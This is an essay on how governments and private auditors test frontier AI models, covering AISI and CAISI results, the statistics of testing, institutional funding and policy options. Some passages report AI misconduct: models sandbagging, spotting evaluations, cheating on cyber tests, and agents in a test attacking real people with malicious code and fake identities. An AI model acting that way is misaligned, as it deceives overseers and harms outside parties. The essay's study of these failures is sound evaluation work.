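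In mid-2025, then, the models' written advice was much better than most novices' ability to use it. AISI's own laboratory studies seem more alarming. AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard practical tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures, and the keenest participants may have been the ones who used the model most. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success at growing cells.

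Their result was also soon out of date. They published it six months after the trial ended, and by late 2026 the models they used were well behind the frontier. An eight-week trial is also too long for a 30-day review. The best use of such trials may be to calibrate cheaper, automated tests. If researchers know what happened in the laboratory with models that scored 60% on an automated test, they have a better idea of what to expect from one that scores 90%.

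### What governments have found

The Frontier AI Trends Report is the fullest set of government results. It draws on two years of tests and more than 30 systems.

| AISI test | Earlier result | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
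| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts (2022) | Up to 60% above experts |

The self-replication tasks cover skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. A model would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all of them about 13% of the time. AISI also found that models did worse at the later stages, such as installing a copy and keeping it running.

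AISI did not name the models in the report, so readers can use it to follow the field as a whole but not to choose between products. Its trends are also out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. At the older rate, tasks become 2.8 times longer in a year; at the newer rate, nearly six times longer. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

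The American centre, which was still called CAISI at the time, has published comparisons of Chinese and American models. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) used nine sets of tasks in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed a method from school examinations, called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

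1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. CAISI found the values that best fitted all the results and put them on a scale where each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a question that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of answering correctly, GPT-5.5 would be right about 93% of the time.

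CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The difference came from the choice of tests. On one public mathematics contest, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, but on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Companies can choose tests on which their models score well, and models may have seen public questions in training.

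A US government body might also want to find that American models are ahead. CAISI guarded against this by choosing its tests before it saw the results, although outsiders cannot check a private test. AISI had less reason to favour either side, and it found a smaller gap on cyber tasks alone. DeepSeek V4 and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

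In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights within days. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the frontier. Kimi K3 was asked to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It never achieved full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the range in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Three months earlier, Mythos had been the first model to finish that range, and Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous to release generally. A comparison with the frontier can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is,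 because the best models keep improving while the networks that attackers target mostly stay the same.

In July 2026, NIST also opened a broader testing service, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, with three image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Data owners lend material that no model has trained on, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the scores by name. NIST (2026) hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but started with the results of a single model. The service measures how useful models are more than how dangerous they are. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations, and it took comments on the draft until October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

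### Why danger is easier to show than safety

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 200 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 200 failures is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1.5%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the 95% upper limit.

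A low success rate may be good enough for an attacker. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This matters most where failed attempts take little time and success is easy to recognise. A program can check within seconds whether an attack on a piece of software worked, so someone could run hundreds of attempts overnight. A failed attempt to grow a virus can take weeks, and the person may not know what went wrong.

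The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts are a fair sample of what attackers would do, which is often untrue. If a model fails 200 times because its scaffold lacks a necessary tool, it will still fail after 2,000 attempts, but an attacker who adds the tool may succeed immediately. Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance, but it doesn't correct flaws in the test's design.

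One real success proves that a model can do a task, even if its other attempts fail. A failure may only reflect a broken test, too small a budget or a model performing below its ability. To show that a model is safe, testers would have to rule out all of these explanations for every dangerous task they could think of, and for some they could not foresee. They also have to check that a success is genuine and that the task resembles the real threat. For example, Mythos succeeded against a network without defenders, and many novices who can produce good laboratory instructions with a model's help would fail at the laboratory work itself.

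### Weak elicitation

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can spend on a task, which keeps costs down and makes comparisons fair. Until recently the limit mattered little. AISI notes that many earlier models soon lost track of what they were doing, so giving them more tokens mostly led to more failure. Newer models can work productively for much longer.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that frontier models could complete longer cyber tasks when given more tokens. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and none finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The upward trend in task length over the previous year was also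 about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek used much smaller budgets, between 500,000 and one million tokens (by a weighted count) on its programming and hacking tests. Its scores on those tests may therefore understate what all the models could do. If the American models would have gained more from extra tokens, the real gap is wider than eight months. Extra computation helps most on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as code or mathematics. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

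AISI's remedy is to report a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, readers know the score is a minimum. The institute is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, which would help a team with 30 days and a fixed amount of money. For now, testers with little time should probably use it for a few long attempts at the hardest tasks, because a small budget cuts those attempts off first.

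An uplift study with inexperienced users may also understate what a practised attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, because the novices did not use them effectively.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test on which every model scores 95% no longer distinguishes between them and leaves little room to measure further progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks had stopped being informative. Recent gains came mostly on the remaining difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real-world risk. An average over the whole test can hide those gains because scores on the many easy questions barely change.

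AISI's cyber ranges also quickly became too easy for the leading models. In April, Mythos became the first model to finish the range called The Last Ones, and by July four publicly released closed models had finished it. The best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts. AISI plans to replace its undefended ranges with ones that have monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. These should also be more realistic, since most companies have at least some defences, but they will take longer to build and run.

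Tests can also become less useful as their answers spread. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using one of those benchmarks early. Models trained on much of the internet can learn the same material. PortBench, DualChem and NIST's testing service all rely on questions that developers have not seen, but this secrecy also keeps other scientists from checking the questions for mistakes. Governments could reduce that problem by letting a few outside experts inspect the questions in confidence, and by publishing questions after retiring them.

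### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI's experiments confirm that models can deliberately underperform when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to escape detection. The institute also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for evidence that models do this unprompted. The search found no model that wrote that it intended to do badly, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The search would have missed a model that kept its intention out of its written reasoning.

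Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and tried to remove clues about where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem. That is true with current methods, but access still helps. Anthropic's researchers could suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test only because they had the weights. AISI has trained probes that look for signs of deliberate failure in a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes kept working as tasks got harder, while monitors that read only the model's output became less accurate. Both did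 worse on a larger model with a more complicated task. Testers should combine several of these methods and be most suspicious when a model does worse at a dangerous task than at a harmless one of similar difficulty.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates results. In AISI's cyber tests, some models searched the internet for the solution or attacked the testing software instead of the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. These rates are minimums, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable check. AISI therefore has people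 read the transcripts for its published results, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its scores. A short review may not leave time for this reading.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that went badly wrong in late July 2026. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models, with the internet switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

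The incident is hard to interpret as a test of the model's tendencies. AISI cannot be sure when the agent understood it was acting on the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. An error in the set-up also made some agents believe they could not solve the task within its limits, though others misbehaved when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But users also give agents impossible tasks and incomplete instructions, so these flaws in the test are only partly reassuring.

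AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitors that can stop a running test. It also checks that tasks have a legitimate solution. The controls make tests safer but less realistic, so models may more easily recognise that they are being tested. Simulated settings are a compromise between safety and realism, and by late September AISI was using them to test models for this kind of attack. In these simulations, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

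### Changes after release

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. In May 2026, a month after its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower. Advice about industrial systems based on the April result would already have been out of date.

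People can do more with a model after its release even if the model doesn't change. Outside programmers write better scaffolds, and in late 2024 the best of these raised the average success rate on a standard software test by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. The price of computation also falls, so more people can afford an attack that needs 100 million tokens. AISI reported in October that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard in open-weight protein models, but later fine-tuning might undo it.

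Governments can deal with some of this by testing again whenever a developer makes a substantial change, and at regular intervals even if it doesn't. For closed models, a second round costs much less than the first because the testers have already built the tasks and tools. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model if retesting reveals a danger, so testers should try to make it as dangerous as they can before its release, using fine-tuning, good scaffolds and a larger budget than most attackers could afford at the time.

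## Who does the testing, and who they answer to

A tester who can repair a weak scaffold or catch a model cheating could earn far more at the company that built the model. Governments have to attract such people on public pay and keep companies and politicians from deciding what they find. The UK's AISI has recruited well. The American centre has about an eighth of AISI's budget, lost two directors between April and July 2026, and has largely stopped publishing.

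### What a public evaluator needs

Testing a frontier model takes several kinds of specialist. Engineers build the scaffolds and simulated networks, security researchers and biologists design the tasks, and statisticians work out which conclusions the scores can support. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes four AISI experts trying to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. A test like this needs someone who can write the algorithm and someone who can tell whether the instructions would work, because a fluent but useless recipe would be a false alarm.

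Evaluators also need computing power, and more of it as models learn to work for longer. Suppose a team sets a model 50 cyber tasks, runs each one ten times and allows 100 million tokens per attempt, the same allowance AISI used when it tested Mythos on a simulated network. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each attempt costs $1,000 and testing this one model costs $500,000, or 5% of CAISI's annual budget. A developer can waive the charge, but the testers then depend on its generosity. With an open-weight model, they have to find the computers themselves. Tests that use classified information about weapons also require secure buildings and staff with security clearance.

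| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (about $88 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget; about €9 million of testing contracts offered in 2025 |
| People | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not testers |
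| Computing | Priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion | No dedicated supercomputer | Can hire outside evaluators |
| Answers to | Ministers, and through them Parliament | NIST and the Commerce Department, with informal reports to the White House | The Commission |

The entry on CAISSI's computing power is only inferred from its small budget, and the centre may well borrow machines from other agencies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts that budget at about one-eighth of the British figure. The British figures come from AISI and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced the additional £120 million. If ministers spread that over three years, AISI would have about £106 million a year, roughly 14 times as much as CAISSI.

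Ten million dollars would pay only 40 specialists for a year if each costs $250,000 including overheads, and it would leave nothing for computing. The EU AI Office has more than 40 staff, but they also handle policy, research and support for European AI companies. The Commission therefore pays outside contractors for some of its testing expertise, and the 2025 contracts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

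### Recruiting on public pay

AISI's technical staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for a British civil servant, but The Star reports that many of them gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

The institute reaches £145,000 by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary salary. In one senior grade, the base salary is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so it comes to about £19,900 a year instead of about £42,000 on the whole package. The allowance lets AISI compete on take-home pay without raising the salary scale for everyone else in government.

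Besides pay, AISI promises recruits early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product. Applicants for technical jobs take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Candidates for non-technical jobs do not have to answer in the rigid formats that civil service interviews often use. Some employees described their time there to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave after a few years.

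AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, which matters because many specialists live abroad. An American leads one of its red teams. Security clearance is harder to arrange. The standard level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved to the UK may therefore be able to attack a model's safeguards but not see the intelligence on which attacks matter most.

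Recruiting from industry also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible, so the sale probably cost him a lot of money. Selling shares removes a financial interest, but it doesn't help with a tester who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years and would rather not annoy the company now. Governments could require a waiting period before such moves, but a long one would put off some of the people they most want to hire.

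Staff leave AISI too. Jade Leung, who helped establish it, stepped back from her full-time job as chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's careers page also lists a former chief scientist and a former research director. With more than 100 technical staff, AISI can survive such departures more easily than a centre with a few dozen.

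### A year at the American centre

In 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI and made the centre industry's main point of contact in the American government, according to NIST (2025). In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported instead that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

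A new director's recent job at a company is a legitimate concern if the director will be testing that company's models. But a government that rules out everyone from the leading developers also rules out most of the people who have built a frontier model. The government could have asked Burns to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic. Those precautions would not have helped him if officials objected to the company's politics.

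His replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. CyberScoop reported that the Commerce Department gave no further details and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the centre. Raman still held both jobs in November.

Meanwhile the centre had stopped publishing most of its results. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop until the administration had put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). By that site's count, the centre had already produced more than 40 evaluations. Companies would still submit models for evaluation.

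Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. That argument is much weaker for a model anyone can download, since a foreign intelligence service can run its own tests on it. At the end of June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again, in the interest of American competitiveness (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter cited the centre's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, which could help companies decide which model to buy.

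The centre still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, and Scale AI released the DualChem chemistry test in October. But by August members of Congress were asking why the centre's own reports had stopped. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In the autumn the centre took its present name, CAISSI. Then, in November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved in managing the centre. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

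Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. The end of regular publication makes this fear harder to dismiss. Suppose the centre finds that a popular American model helps novices attack power stations, and a White House adviser asks for a milder summary. Anyone could compare the summary with the centre's scores if it had already published them, but otherwise only a leak would reveal the change.

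Others argue that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the American system is voluntary and a worrying test result may achieve nothing unless someone powerful asks the company to act on it. By November, however, the centre's funding was still $10 million and it had no permanent director.

AISI shows that an evaluator can be close to a head of government and still publish. Leung was the prime minister's adviser on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* mentions "direct lines to No. 10", and AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). These links are public, and AISI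 regularly publishes results, although it keeps much of its research private.

AISI has been less attentive to Parliament. In July 2026 a Commons committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI took almost two months to reply, and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told AISI's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The slow reply is a small failing, but it matters because no statute sets out AISI's duties, and parliamentary questions are among the few formal checks on it.

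### A law for the American centre

A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would give the American centre a legal basis. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

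Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but did not want the argument to endanger the bill. Even the final figure would be a rough ceiling, because Congress has to provide the money through separate spending laws.

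By mid-September, neither this bill nor any other AI bill that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre or change its purpose. To protect its findings as well, Congress would need to give it a duty to publish and limit the grounds on which officials could remove its director.

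### Federally funded research centres

Federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do secret technical work for the US government without being part of it. Universities and non-profit organisations run them under long-term government contracts. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint several of these centres as outside assessors under Trump's order, because the NSA now both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and applies it.

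Suppose a new model scores low on the NSA's benchmark because the testers' scaffold lacked a common hacking tool. The NSA would conclude that the model was not covered, and nobody outside the agency could notice the mistake. Under the proposal, a research centre would examine the assessment and could find the mistake, though federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing, in which outside assessors check a service's security before agencies authorise its use.

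These centres have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The Federation accepts that another layer of checking would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the contracts already exist.

Assessors who are independent of developers can still depend on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already funds much of their work. A laboratory might hesitate to tell such an important client that its benchmark is wrong. Congress could reduce the problem by having another body choose the assessor and requiring the assessor to send its disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified reports.

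### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for private audits. It was published by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. Auditors would test models and check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. For example, a company might claim that no employee can copy a model's weights without a colleague's approval. An auditor could check this by inspecting the access records, interviewing staff and trying to get round the rule, but not by querying the model.

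The plan defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time with limited access. At the highest level, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. These labels would be useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from two weeks of prompting a model to a year of inspections.

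Private auditors can pay staff more than governments can, and they can specialise. They can see company secrets under contract, but they need government clearance to use classified information about weapons. Their biggest weakness is that the company they examine usually pays them.

Finance shows the risk of relying on evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate for income. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect their work. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business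 elsewhere. An official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasts of house prices also contributed, but the agencies had little commercial reason to question them.

An experiment in India suggests a remedy. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, took a random group of these factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted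 less. Judgements about a frontier model are harder to repeat than pollution readings, so spot checks would probably catch fewer errors in AI audits, but random assignment and central payment would work in the same way.

### Licensed verification bodies

Governments could also license private bodies to verify AI systems. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a version of this in which the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving it. Each developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the government can revoke the licence of any regulator that does poor work.

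An early version of SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would have let developers seek voluntary certification from a licensed body and given those certified a defence against some lawsuits. That would encourage companies to take part, but if the body carelessly certified a dangerous product, people harmed by it would also find it harder to get compensation.

Competition between licensed bodies could produce better tests or ones that are easier to pass. If one body takes two weeks to certify a model and its rivals take three months, developers have a reason to choose the faster one. Officials would have to work out whether the faster body was efficient or careless, perhaps by repeating some of its tests. Licensing could reduce the number of testers a government employs, but the government would still need some very good ones to check the licensed bodies' work.

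### The FRONTIER Act and the Joint Commitment

American companies have few federal legal duties to submit to such audits. On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require independent audits, incident reports, risk-management frameworks and continuing assessments. The requirements would vary by the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies that spend substantial amounts on AI research and development, so most start-ups would not be covered. The sponsors also want uniform national rules to replace differing state rules.

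The audits' value would depend on who chose the auditor, what the auditor could access and who could read the findings. If a developer could pick the auditor and publish only a favourable summary, the law would repeat the weaknesses of credit rating. The bill has support from both parties, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is among its original cosponsors. But the president opposes federal AI legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, called agreement "elusive" in September.

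At the end of that month the White House chose a voluntary pledge instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points on independent audits and internal controls. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether models behave as intended) and to give oversight staff enough authority. An independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports on these controls.

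A board committee could help when executives ignore warnings from their staff. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A committee might have learned of those concerns if employees could report to it directly, but probably not if it saw only reports written by the same executives.

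The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims to the public, which might cover a broken promise, but Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement "a start", and it could become one if Congress based a law on its promises.

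### Choosing between them

| | Skill | Conflict of interest | Access to secrets | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong at AISI; limited by money at CAISSI | No fees from developers, but political pressure and staff who may return to industry | Can use classified information; access to company secrets is often voluntary | Through ministers and legislators, if it publishes |
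| Federally funded research centre | Strong in defence and cybersecurity | No money from developers, but dependent on a government sponsor | Secure buildings and cleared staff | Indirect, through the sponsor |
| Private auditor | Can pay market salaries | Severe if the developer chooses and pays | Company secrets by contract; classified ones only with clearance | Weak unless the law requires publication |
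| Licensed verification body | Depends on the licensing standard | Bodies may compete to be lenient | Same as a private auditor | Officials can revoke its licence |

Government staff and federally funded centres are the natural choice for tests involving weapons, because the testers need classified information and a secure place to work. Private auditors are better suited to checking a company's security and internal controls, which takes a lot of time inside the company but rarely requires classified information.

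Developers should pay for private audits without choosing the auditors. If the six signers of the Joint Commitment each contributed $10 million a year to a central fund, the fund would have six times CAISSI's budget. Each contribution would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model costs. A public body could then assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their work.

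Every evaluator should also have the right to publish a short statement without permission from the developer or a politician. It could give the model's name, the access the testers had, who paid them and what they concluded, but leave out details that would help an attacker.

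## How a test result becomes a decision

An evaluator can publish a worrying result and have no say in what happens to the model. In the United Kingdom, the developer decides under its own rules. In the European Union, the Commission can overrule the developer, though usually only after the model goes on sale. The US government has no licensing system, but in June 2026 it forced one company to switch off two models and persuaded another to restrict a release.

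### Four steps from finding to action

Suppose testers find that a new model takes over a weakly defended company network in seven of ten attempts. Someone has to compare that result with a capability threshold. If the threshold is success in at least half of attempts, the model has crossed it.

The next step is to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on much more than the test score. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to misuse the model in a year, its safeguards stop 98% of them, and each of the remaining 20 carries out one attack that costs the victim £500,000. The expected damage is £10 million a year. If the safeguards stop only 80%, it is £100 million, even though the model's test score is the same.

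If the risk is too high, someone has to choose a response. Stronger safeguards keep the model available to most users. A limited release, like Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, gives access only to vetted customers. Delaying the release gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find. Withdrawing a model that people already use is possible only if the developer has kept the weights to itself.

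The last step is an appeal. A developer needs the right to contest a decision based on a faulty test, and the rules have to specify whether the model stays on sale during the appeal.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Officials set a secret one for cyber abilities; developers set the rest | The developer | The developer, which must justify it to the EU AI Office |
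| Acceptable risk | The developer, unless officials object | The developer | The developer first, but the Commission can disagree |
| Response | The developer, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | The developer; ministers can only ask | The developer first, but the Commission can demand changes or withdrawal |
| Appeal | Mostly within the Commerce Department | No decision to appeal against | The EU's courts |

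### Thresholds and acceptable risk

Developers wrote most of the thresholds now in use. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI rated a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model at that level needed safeguards before release, and one at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development.

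Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed such a line. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, but applied them because it could no longer rule out the need. That is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test, but it was the company's choice. OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, since one company's restraint achieves less once the same danger is available elsewhere, but it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others.

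In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set numerical limits on risk for other industries. It treats a member of the public's risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For an accident at a major site that kills 50 or more people, the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year.

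Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Engineers have decades of records on how often valves and pumps fail, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes. A stated limit would still be useful because it would show how cautious the thresholds need to be. If a government accepted a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of such an accident from AI as a whole, and there were 20 frontier models, each could contribute only about 1 in 100,000. A developer judging only its own model has no reason to make that calculation.

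### The EU's code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that has a model with systemic risk and doesn't sign must convince the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign that summer, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

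That chapter requires developers to consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer also describes the safeguards it will apply at each tier and estimates when its models will pass the next tier.

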